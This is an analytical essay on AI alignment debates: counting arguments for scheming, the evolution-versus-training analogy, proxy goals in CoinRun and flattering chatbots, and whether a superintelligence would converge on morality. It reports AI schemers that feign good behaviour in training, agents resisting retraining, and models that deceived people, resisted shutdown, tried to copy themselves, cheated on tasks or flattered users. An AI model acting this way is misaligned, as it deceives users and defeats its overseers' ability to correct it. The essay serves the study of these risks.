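Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tested the reasoning on a case where researchers already know the answer. They were responding to an argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. According to the argument, schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible AIs that do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer.

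Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument with a neural network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. Researchers trained it on 992 of the 100 million such problems, and it learned to solve problems it had never seen. By the counting argument, it should have memorised the 992 and failed at nearly everything else, because countless functions give the right answers to those problems and arbitrary answers to the rest. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from all those that fit the training problems would get only about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 right. Wider networks can represent more functions, including bad ones, yet they usually generalise better.

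Networks can generalise badly. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of examples. It learned the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Networks like this lie close to the ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training doesn't lead to them. In one case, ordinary training produced a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data. Training therefore doesn't sample evenly from all the functions that fit the training data.

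Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The parody alone doesn't support such a low figure. A steward and a scheming pi-calculator would both get new sums right, so correct answers don't change the odds between them, as with the tests discussed earlier.

To justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent, Belrose and Pope need evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular. They briefly point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This is relevant, but the tendency can't be very strict, because capable systems routinely respond sharply to small differences, such as a single "not" that reverses the meaning of an instruction.

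Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he preferred a more guarded version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He thinks that because there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason to think training would avoid them all. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that people could have said the same about memorising, and would have been wrong.

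They would have been wrong, but perhaps not unreasonable. Before the success of large networks, many researchers expected models with more parameters than data points to memorise their training data, and experiments then changed their minds. If Carlsmith's argument sets only a prior, evidence about training should likewise override it. The argument is then a reason to investigate scheming and take it seriously in the meantime, but it can't justify confidence that scheming will happen.

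### Whether goals are the right things to count

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a way to choose between groupings. Under his proposal, if one quantity explains another, we should apply the principle of indifference to the one that explains the other. For an AI, this might seem to favour counting goals over counting behaviours, because an AI behaves as it does in order to reach its goal.

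Belrose and Pope reject this picture of an AI as a general-purpose planner with a slot that could hold any goal, which they call goal realism. They think training is unlikely to produce such a design because the ability to serve every possible goal takes a lot of resources, and a system can do better on its actual tasks by specialising. They think an AI instead learns many habits that different situations activate, and people may or may not find it convenient to summarise those habits as a goal.

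They add that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it flexibly. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With more plans to choose from, it would pick ones that happen to get low scores because the scoring is flawed, such as a plan that has the staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

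This is a good warning against treating every internal score as a final goal. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence that makes its own plans and pursues the same ends in many different situations, which is the counting argument's subject. Even if such a system did have a goal slot, Huemer's rule wouldn't justify spreading probability evenly over goals. In a trained system, the training process explains how a particular goal got into the slot, so under Huemer's rule the forecaster should start from that process.

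### Simplicity and the share of parameters

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to Belrose and Pope that they should have counted programs instead of functions. Many different programs can compute the same function, and more of them compute a simple function because it leaves more of the program free to vary.

For example, suppose a toy network has 20 on-off switches as its parameters. A general rule for addition uses 5 switches and the other 15 make no difference, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings compute the same function. Memorising the training answers uses 18 switches. The other two determine what the network does with new problems, so the four possible settings compute four different functions. Someone who counts functions will therefore expect memorising by four to one, while someone who counts settings will expect the general rule by 8,192 to one.

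Counting settings gives the right answer about addition because it favours simplicity. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made the same connection, calling the counting argument and the simplicity argument "two sides of the same coin". A simplicity prior assigns less probability to hypotheses with longer descriptions, typically halving it for each extra bit. In the toy network, each extra switch that a function needs likewise halves the number of settings that compute it.

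This measure could make the steward look unlikely when applied to goals. Suppose "calculate decimals of pi" takes 5 switches to specify and "help people live well" takes 15. The pi goal then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many settings. Training could correct this by removing goals that lead to bad answers, but the same commenter argues that it won't if the AI can already scheme. An AI with almost any goal would then give good answers to get through training, so training wouldn't remove the simple goals.

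The commenter accepts that the argument is weak if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver has to track both the truth and its story. A prior that favours fast programs as well as short ones would therefore favour honesty to some degree, though it is unclear how much in a real network.

Another commenter wondered what counting adds when some possibilities are more likely than others. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Its bias is very probably close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value for the bias is wrong. Similarly, it doesn't matter much that there are many bad goals if training concentrates most of the probability on a few good ones.

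How simple a goal is also depends on the language used to describe it. Belrose and Pope point out that if a language is efficient, meaning that it gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then calling a goal simple amounts to calling it likely. The figures of 5 and 15 switches above are invented. A network trained on human writing may already represent something close to human welfare, because predicting what people write requires that concept. Making welfare the goal might then take only 4 switches, enough to point to the existing representation, and the welfare goal would have twice as many settings as the pi goal. But a network might also have a ready-made representation of what people applaud, which is a different goal and perhaps just as easy to point to.

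It makes more sense to count parameter settings than goals, because training adjusts the parameters. But nobody understands a large network well enough to work out what share of its possible settings would give it a particular goal. Even that share wouldn't be the probability of the goal, because training moves step by step from one initial setting, and some settings are much easier to reach than others.

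### Legs, proteins and reachable minds

A commenter on the 2026 essay about Bertrand's paradox thought the choice of measure might not matter much. He argued that there may be no correct way to spread probability over possible AIs, but friendly ones will get a tiny share under almost any measure, unless somebody builds in very specific information that favours them.

The essay calls this a counting argument about counting arguments and gives a biological counterexample. It supposes that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce one with legs. A forecaster who knew only this would expect intelligent animals to lack legs, but natural selection favours legs in many environments. According to the essay, nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that selects against killing people as reliably as natural selection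 favours legs.

Gyges makes a similar point by comparing the argument about AI with one that creationists use. They calculate the odds of a working protein forming by chance and conclude that evolution is impossible. But evolution makes new proteins by modifying existing ones. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so one can arise from the other through small changes, no matter how many useless proteins are possible. AI developers likewise start with existing systems and human-produced data. The closest thing to a random draw in machine learning is an untrained network, and its output is noise.

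This is a strong reply to anyone who treats training as a random draw. Gyges also claims that counting is the core of Yudkowsky's case for expecting catastrophe. That seems overstated, because Yudkowsky also argues from how natural selection shaped human desires, which is a claim about a particular process. Gyges accepts, too, that an AI could learn values that concern humans and are bad for them. So the similarity between new systems and old ones makes purely random goals unlikely, but doesn't by itself make the steward's goal likely.

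The commenter and the essay's author disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, though less the further it is from how people really train AIs. They still disagreed about whether to start with a number. The commenter proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, and asked how anyone could accept it without having a probability in mind. Accepting the bet implies only that the person puts the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion. Someone can be willing to take many such bets without a settled view of where the chance lies between, say, 20 and 80 per cent.

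### Hanson, Yudkowsky and untested abstractions

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated how quickly an AI could improve itself, and soon disagreed about method. Hanson thought it was too easy to invent new abstractions about the distant future. He wanted forecasters to test abstractions on nearby cases, where there is plenty of data, and apply only the successful ones to cases they know little about. Yudkowsky replied that several abstractions can fit the nearby data equally well and still give different predictions about something new. He especially distrusted generalisations from human experience alone. He felt "slightly less nervous" about departing from tested abstractions when he was making an antiprediction and had several simple arguments for it.

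The two methods led to very different levels of confidence. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson put the chance that a single unfriendly AI would suddenly take over the world at under 1 per cent, though he added that even 1 per cent would be serious. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that a sudden takeover was possible, then writing as if he had shown it was inevitable. Yudkowsky accepted 10 dollars from a third reader and promised to pay 1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligence without any attention to making it friendly and the world doesn't end.

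Yudkowsky is right that humans are a narrow sample. Every highly intelligent mind we know has a sense of humour, but that reveals little about minds with a different origin. Hanson's demand for nearby tests is still useful here, and Belrose and Pope's parody is in effect such a test. Counting functions fails it badly, while counting parameter settings does much better, at least in outline, so there is a stronger case for trying the latter on goals. As Yudkowsky would point out, though, success with sums doesn't guarantee success with the goals of a system that knows it is in training.

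Yudkowsky also draws on two standard rules of probability. The first is that adding detail to a claim can't make it more probable. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence won't care about people, and a 1 per cent chance that an uncaring one will want paperclips. The chance of an uncaring paperclip maximiser is then 0.5 per cent. A story in which its factories spread from the Earth into space is less likely still, although the vivid detail makes it easier to believe.

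The other rule is that a conclusion is more probable when it could be true in several independent ways. Yudkowsky quotes a remark that lawyers avoid this kind of argument because a list of alternative motives for a murder sounds weaker than a single story. Suppose a superintelligence could end up not caring about people because its designers chose another goal, because training left it with a proxy goal, or because it revised its goals later. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

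It is hard to check whether the three routes are independent. Suppose all three depend on uncaring goals being common among the goals an AI could easily acquire, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are. If so, each route has a 60 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others, and if not, none of them happens. Each still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47 per cent. Adding more routes that depend on the same assumption could never raise that chance above 50 per cent.

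## The human sweet tooth and evolution as an analogy for training

One of those routes, a proxy goal acquired in training, has a precedent in biology. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, yet people who know this still use contraception and put calorie-free sweeteners in their coffee. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI training works similarly. They expect a superintelligence to want things its makers never intended, and don't expect it to spare people while pursuing those things.

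### Squirrels and taste buds

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the book's website, begins with squirrels. Many of their ancestors starved in winter before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the urge became a compulsion. An urge to bury nuts was enough to get squirrels through the winter long before any of them could have had a brain that understands winter, eating and mating, and how they are connected. A squirrel would need such a brain to hoard nuts because it wanted descendants and had worked out that it would need food to live until spring.

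The urge doesn't even work especially well. Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which squirrels failed to recover 70 per cent or more of the nuts they had hidden, apparently because they forgot where they had put them. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak if experimenters have silenced it.

Human taste has a similar origin. To make people want nutritious food as such, selection would have needed genes for a concept of health, genes for knowing which foods are healthy, and genes that turned this knowledge into desire. Attaching pleasure to the taste of sugar was much easier, and the sweet foods available to our ancestors were usually nutritious. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen describes taste as a substitute for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poisoning that might have killed it.

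Technology then separated the taste from the benefit. People learned to make foods far sweeter than any fruit, and eventually sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. They also learned what the taste was for, and kept it anyway. (Yudkowsky and Soares accept that knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat.)

Gradient descent, the method used to train present AI systems, measures how well a network does on some examples and adjusts its parameters in the direction that would have improved the result. Like natural selection, it strengthens whatever works, regardless of why. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it will therefore tend to find shallow drives that produce good behaviour, because these are easier to find than an understanding of what the developers want and a desire to bring it about. Once the system is much more capable, it will have options that never came up in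 training, and it will use them to satisfy its drives.

They consider the squirrel-like stage fairly likely but not certain. They say the feedback would be ambiguous even if training produced only careful planners with long-term goals. An assistant that helps people may receive the same scores as one that gets people to say it has helped.

### What the book predicts

The book illustrates its prediction with a story, summarised in *IABIED Book Review*, about two aliens who try to work out what humans will want. One alien reasons that because selection rewards reproduction, humans will care only about reproduction, so they will eat only for nourishment and have sex only to produce children. The other expects humans to have various drives that went along with reproduction, and to value the objects of those drives for their own sake. The second alien is right about the kind of goals humans will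 have, but that isn't enough for it to predict that humans will make sucralose.

The book gives the example of Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to delight its users so that they keep paying. If Mink became very powerful, the conversations it liked most might differ from those with delighted users as much as sucralose differs from fruit. Mink might exchange nonsense strings that no user ever typed during training with puppets that had replaced the users. Yudkowsky and Soares chose this bizarre outcome to show why they think nobody could work out the details beforehand, and they don't claim to know that Mink would want it.

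They write that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". On this view, the world states the AI ranks highest won't be the ones its trainers had in mind, nobody can name them in advance, and people would find little or nothing of value in them.

These claims need different amounts of evidence. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, another page on the book's website, says that an AI's preferences will be weird and "at least slightly different" from what anyone intended. Almost any imperfection in training would make that true, and the sweet tooth supports this claim best. Getting from a slight difference to a worthless world requires a further argument about what happens when a very powerful agent optimises for slightly wrong goals.

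### Where training differs from evolution

Critics of the analogy point to three differences between natural selection and gradient descent. Some of them prefer to compare training to animal breeding, which falls between the two.

| | Natural selection | Animal breeding | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides success | Survival and reproduction, with nobody in charge | A breeder's choice of parents | Scores from examples and tests that developers choose |
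| What it changes | The genome, which guides how a brain develops | The genome | The network's parameters directly |
| What the learner understands about the target | Nothing, until very recently in humans | Usually nothing | Often a good deal, from human text |

The second difference is more than a thousandfold. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's website, puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. A language model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. The genome also doesn't store what a person learns during life, so selection can shape that learning only indirectly, for example by making sugar pleasant.

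Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference and think it makes matters worse. They argue that because the genome has so little room, the simplest way for evolution to produce someone who seemed like a good friend was to produce someone who was one. Similarly, our ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe, so selection sometimes produced people who care about honesty itself. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so they argue it can produce friendly behaviour without friendship, just as a person can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

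*Human Values Are Contingent* makes a related argument about empathy. People may feel for one another partly because a brain can use its own machinery to imagine another brain of the same kind. A network doesn't begin with a humanlike brain to reuse in this way.

These are good reasons not to expect training to reproduce human kindness by the route evolution took, but they also weaken the sweet tooth analogy. If natural selection produced a crude proxy because it had to work through a small genome, a method that can adjust every parameter may have less need for one. The authors also say that rerunning evolution from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results. If so, the drives humans ended up with reveal little about the drives a quite different process would produce.

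The third difference affects the claim that simple drives are easier to find than the goal itself. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that selection could not have made early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before developers reward them for either. Carlsmith acknowledges that understanding a concept doesn't make a system care about it. But a goal that the network already represents is easier to acquire, as in the toy network where pointing to an existing idea of human welfare took only 4 switches.

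### Breeding people for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed animal breeding as a better comparison than evolution in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). His main reason is that people can deliberately shape training, as breeders shape a breed. He imagines breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, and thinks this would quite likely work, at least across the range of behaviour that humans show now. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

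*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a later essay replying to the book, also argues that training a model for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection.

Christiano draws only a tentative conclusion from the comparison, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. A superintelligence may also be past the point where he expects breeding to fail. His argument is more encouraging about earlier systems, which might help people train their successors.

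Breeders can select only for what they observe, and they get other traits too. People who bred pugs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A programme that bred people for friendliness could likewise produce good actors, if the breeders couldn't tell real friendliness from acting. Natural selection has the same limitation. Tigers look bright orange to humans, but deer see orange poorly, so hunting deer did little to select against the colour. Someone who knew only that tigers need to hide from deer could easily have failed to predict their colour.

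Christiano also disputes the idea that training must handle one drastic leap from low to high intelligence. He expects developers to continue training as intelligence gradually increases, which would give them many chances to notice a proxy goal diverging from the intended one. This would help less if the system were already clever enough to hide the difference.

### Pope's case against the analogy

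Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the parody of the counting argument, thinks evolution is weak evidence about training. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he responds to the ice cream example by arguing that our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection never had a chance to act against a taste for it. Developers can see how a system responds to the equivalent of ice cream and correct it during training.

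This works for temptations that developers can foresee or create. Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about options that nobody has thought of, because a superintelligence would invent them. But developers may not need to foresee each one. A person who has learned not to steal usually applies the lesson to objects invented later. The history of ice cream can't settle whether a network will generalise as well, because that depends on its training.

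Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is about a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities. For most of evolutionary history, whatever an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans could pass on substantial knowledge, their abilities grew much faster than their genes changed. Pope thinks AI developers have already made the equivalent change, because they spend most of their computing power training one large model instead of starting millions of small ones from scratch.

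His essay is about abilities, but the point is also relevant to goals. Culture produced sucralose too quickly for natural selection to respond, but gradient descent can keep adjusting an AI's goals as its abilities grow, provided developers keep training it and their feedback remains accurate.

Pope prefers to compare training with the way a person acquires values during life, because learning directly changes the connections in a brain. *IABIED Book Review* quotes him but finds the evolution analogy relevant in one respect. In a common method of training language models, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the main model. The reward model is a bit like the part of the genome that determines what a person will find pleasant, and the main model is like the person who learns from those pleasures. The main model could therefore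 learn a proxy for the reward model's scores, which are themselves a proxy for what people prefer. However, developers can replace a faulty reward model much faster than natural selection can replace a taste for sugar.

Someone who knew nothing about deep learning might do better to compare it to evolution than to a car or a rock. A commenter on *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* grants this, but thinks that even a little knowledge of deep learning makes the analogy unnecessary. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist argues that evolution is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. That is a reason to look at evolution first, but it becomes less important as researchers learn how trained networks generalise.

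### Moving the coin

In 2022, researchers tested this kind of failure in a video game called CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which they always placed at the end of the level during training. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still made its way skillfully to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. In a companion experiment, they trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the same corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent often still went to that corner.

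*IABIED Book Review* describes the coin experiment and lists several goals that fit the training levels equally well: going to the coin, the end of the level, a yellow thing or a round thing. As with the two treatments discussed earlier, an agent would perform the same in training with any of them. Which goal it acquires then depends on what is easier for the network to learn.

More varied training can break the tie. Suppose researchers move the coin in 20 of 1,000 training levels. An agent that seeks the coin can collect all 1,000, while one that runs to the end collects 980 if it misses every moved coin. This difference pushes gradient descent towards the first agent, but 2 per cent might be too small to matter if coins are much harder to recognise than the end of a level. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random during training helps the agent learn to go to the coin.

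This remedy assumes that the agent won't resist further training. An agent that could plan might resist, just as Omohundro's chess-playing robot would protect its goal. Developers would therefore need to vary the training before the agent could recognise and obstruct attempts to change its goals.

The coin and maze experiments are better evidence for the book's first claim than the sweet tooth is, because they use the same general kind of training as current AI systems and the researchers could change one thing at a time. But the proxy goals in these experiments weren't strange, and anyone who looked at the training levels could have listed "go to the end" as a possibility. The agents also had no understanding of what their designers intended, so they resemble the squirrel more than the person who understands reproduction and uses contraception anyway.

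### Flattery and other faults in language models

Large language models have some idea of what their developers intend, but they still flatter people. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to training that often rewarded flattery, and compare the result to a squirrel's urge to hoard. They think a system that wanted to improve users' lives would praise them only when it helped. Instead, some models have kept flattering users even when this contributed to psychosis.

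Flattery is a good example of a proxy goal in a system people actually use, but it isn't a very alien goal, since plenty of people flatter others to get approval. *IABIED Book Review* quotes a critical essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which argues more generally that the bad behaviour the book cites is "distinctly human, not alien".

Carlsmith finds much the same in other tests. Models have deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as completing a task, being helpful or avoiding harm. Some may value power or survival for its own sake. As of November 2025, he thought researchers had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, but he warned that this could change fast.

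In a talk the next month, Carlsmith gave several reasons to think that AI motives might be alien after all, such as how differently AI systems are built from humans. He also quoted a model's private reasoning, published by OpenAI, about whether to cheat on a task. The reasoning repeatedly drifted into phrases about "illusions" and "watchers" that made little sense. Carlsmith thought it could reasonably give the impression of an alien mind, but said it was unclear how to interpret the text. Strange wording doesn't by itself show a strange final goal, and the part that people could follow was about whether to cheat and whether anyone would notice, which human students also think about.

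Heylighen goes further and argues that language models have no drives of their own. He thinks living things get their values from the need to keep themselves alive. A language model takes its goals from the user's prompt and its values from human writing, so he would expect neither strange final goals nor a struggle for survival. This account fits a chatbot answering a question better than it fits a system that developers have rewarded for completing long tasks. Training can produce stable tendencies in a system with no body to keep alive, as it did in CoinRun.

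### Whether strange goals have to be dangerous

Carlsmith, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, thinks it quite plausible that the motives of present AI systems would look very strange if people fully understood them. But he disagrees with the book about what this implies. The book assumes that an AI with strange motives would take over and then optimise the world for its favourite outcome, in which case its values would need to be exactly right. Carlsmith wants developers to aim instead for systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error.

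He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty in training but differs in some other cases. This AI might still be honest whenever it matters, just as two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be dishonest and still agree in nearly every real case. Image classifiers likewise make mistakes no human would, such as taking an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, but can still be reliable enough on new photographs to be useful.

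How good a system's concept needs to be depends on how the system uses it. Recognising cats in new photographs requires only a fairly good concept of a cat. Carlsmith suspects that finding the most catlike image possible requires a much better one, because the search may find an image that the concept wrongly rates as catlike. He thinks refusing a dishonest plan is more like recognising a cat, whereas filling the universe with the best possible outcome is more like searching for the most catlike image.

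Suppose an AI's schmonesty leads it to reject 99 per cent of dishonest plans, but the AI also wants power and keeps checking such plans until one gets through. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 plans gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 1,000 plans it is nearly certain. If people have restricted the AI's options so that only five plans could work, the chance is about 5 per cent. This is roughly why Carlsmith wants to limit what AI systems can do as well as what they want, and why he is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability than about a full superintelligence.

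Current AIs are strange mainly in extreme cases. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that a superintelligent AI "would constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase a system's abilities while it has no real opportunity to seize power, then test and train it at its new level before giving it more freedom. Other AIs might also help them judge its work and continue training it on the tasks it actually does.

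His proposals depend on developers being careful and having enough time, and on the system not deliberately misleading them. He also says that relying on strangely motivated AIs that are smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. His argument matters for predicting the ranking mainly because it distinguishes what a system would most like from what it will do. A pi-calculator that firmly refused to take power would still rank Computers first, but it wouldn't try to replace the world's people with machines.

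### What one species can show

Humans show that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants something else, even after that mind learns what the process selected for. This one example disproves the rule that minds always want what they were selected for, but it is weak evidence of how often they don't. Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses equally likely. On the first, 95 per cent of the minds that such processes produce have goals that differ from what was selected for, and on the second, 50 per cent do. Observing one mind whose goals differ multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50 to about 66 per cent. The differences between natural selection and AI training should make the change even smaller.

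Squirrels and beavers are examples only of the early part of the argument, in which simple drives are easier to find than the goal itself. They can't show what happens when an animal comes to understand the goal and can invent new ways to satisfy its drives. Humans are the only species that has done this, and even their case is mixed. Technology gave people contraception and sucralose, but also modern farming and medicine, which helped the population pass eight billion, so the drives haven't failed yet if the measure is how many copies of human genes exist.

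Part of the argument doesn't depend on evolution. A contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023) observes that rewarding a system according to some function doesn't necessarily make maximising that function the system's goal. He says evolution illustrates this well, but so do other examples.

Evolution may also be more predictable than the book's use of it suggests. *The Selfish Machine* suggests that aliens shaped by natural selection would plausibly share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power, because selection is so competitive. If so, we can predict something about the goals a process produces from how it works, even if we can't predict the details.

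### Whether the prediction could be wrong

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* compares the book's method to theology because both build long chains of reasoning about beings nobody can observe and make no predictions that people could test soon. This is a fair complaint about the claim that an AI's preferences will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, since no finite set of tests could show that a system's goals match its makers' intentions exactly.

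The claim that nobody can predict the content of the preferences is easier to test. Carlsmith suggests that suitable experiments on our ancestors would have shown quite clearly that they didn't value reproduction for its own sake. For example, an experimenter could have offered them something sweet with no nourishment. If they kept choosing it, the experimenter would have learned that they wanted sweetness, and could have predicted that their descendants would like sweet things without nutritional value, even without being able to describe sucralose.

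People could similarly write down which proxy goals they expect a new AI model to acquire, then train it and put it in situations where those goals lead to different actions. If their predictions were usually right, "practically impossible to predict" would be wrong about models of that kind. The test would be informative only if the models weren't hiding their goals. It also wouldn't settle what a superintelligence would want, but success with a series of increasingly capable models would make the book's claim less plausible.

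Carlsmith complains that some pessimists count every alarming incident as evidence that goals will be hard to control, but don't count the many cases in which models behave well as evidence against it. To see why this is inconsistent, suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that training produces strange goals, and thinks a certain test would reveal strange behaviour 60 per cent of the time if she is right and 20 per cent of the time if she is wrong. Strange behaviour should raise her confidence to about 92 per cent, and ordinary behaviour should lower it to about 67 per cent. If she replies that present models are so unlike a superintelligence that they would behave well equally often in either case, then their bad behaviour doesn't support her prediction either.

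## Whether a superintelligence would converge on moral truth

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is morally right and come to want it, even if training had first given it a strange goal. If so, anyone who knew what was right could predict how a superintelligence would rank world states, and the details of its training would matter much less.

### Three premises

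The argument has three premises. Each relies on a disputed view in metaethics, the study of what morality is and how anyone could know about it.

| Premise | View it needs | What someone who denies it might say |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | Moral realism: some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them | Moral claims only express attitudes, or are all false |
| A superintelligence would discover them | Moral truths are knowable | Neither reasoning nor evidence can reveal them |
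| Whoever grasps them is moved to act on them | Moral internalism: judging that an act is right necessarily brings some motivation to do it | A person can sincerely judge that an act is right and not care |

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it is true. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower. This suggests that the argument depends on a fairly unusual combination of views, though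 the share of specialists who hold a view isn't the probability that it is true.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objectively correct values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also points out that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. An agent could therefore know a moral law and break it, unless being a "genuine moral agent" already includes wanting to comply.

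Internalism may not close this gap. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement must bring "at least a minimal motivation", and a stronger desire can outweigh a minimal one. Suppose the pi-calculator discovers that it ought to keep people alive and well, and this adds 0.1 to its utility for both Shared and Quiet. Shared rises from 0.001 to 0.101, but Computers is still worth 1.0. The only change in the ranking is that the agent now prefers Quiet to Bare. For Shared to overtake Computers, the moral motive would have to add more than 0.999.

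If the moral motive did outweigh everything else, the superintelligence would rank world states according to the true morality, so forecasters would need to know which morality is true. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence that accepted it would have strong moral reasons to turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom suggested that if people could still choose the machine's values, they could compromise by setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and devoting almost everything else to pleasure.

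### Knowing what is right without caring

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who believes that an umbrella will keep her dry takes it only if she wants to stay dry. On this view, learning a moral truth would give the pi-calculator a new belief but no new desire. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, thought that more rational beings have both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with Hume's view but doesn't depend on it, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them.

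Dung argues that even the strong form of internalism, which allows no exceptions, would not make a superintelligence safe. He considers amoralists, who understand ethics very well but don't feel moved to do what is right. One might be an excellent professor of moral philosophy. Strong internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say that when she calls an act wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because a genuine one would move her. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism would imply only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

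This is a good reply to internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. But some internalists claim instead that anyone who is practically rational will be moved by her moral judgements. On this view, a superintelligence that was unmoved by its moral judgements would be irrational, which seems odd for such a capable agent. The dispute is therefore partly about whether practical rationality involves more than skill at reaching one's goals.

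The philosopher Alan Gewirth, whom Armstrong mentions, argued that consistency alone commits every agent to respecting others. Roughly, an agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, so it must claim a right to them, and it must grant the same right to all other agents. The argument is weakest where it says the agent must claim a right. The pi-calculator needs electricity and would rather people didn't cut it off, but it doesn't have to think they would be wrong to do so. If it claims no right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to others.

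Intelligence and morality might still tend to go together in practice. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists some brilliant people who behaved very badly, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who became a terrorist. We can infer little about a superintelligence from these examples, because all these people started with human emotions and grew up among other humans.

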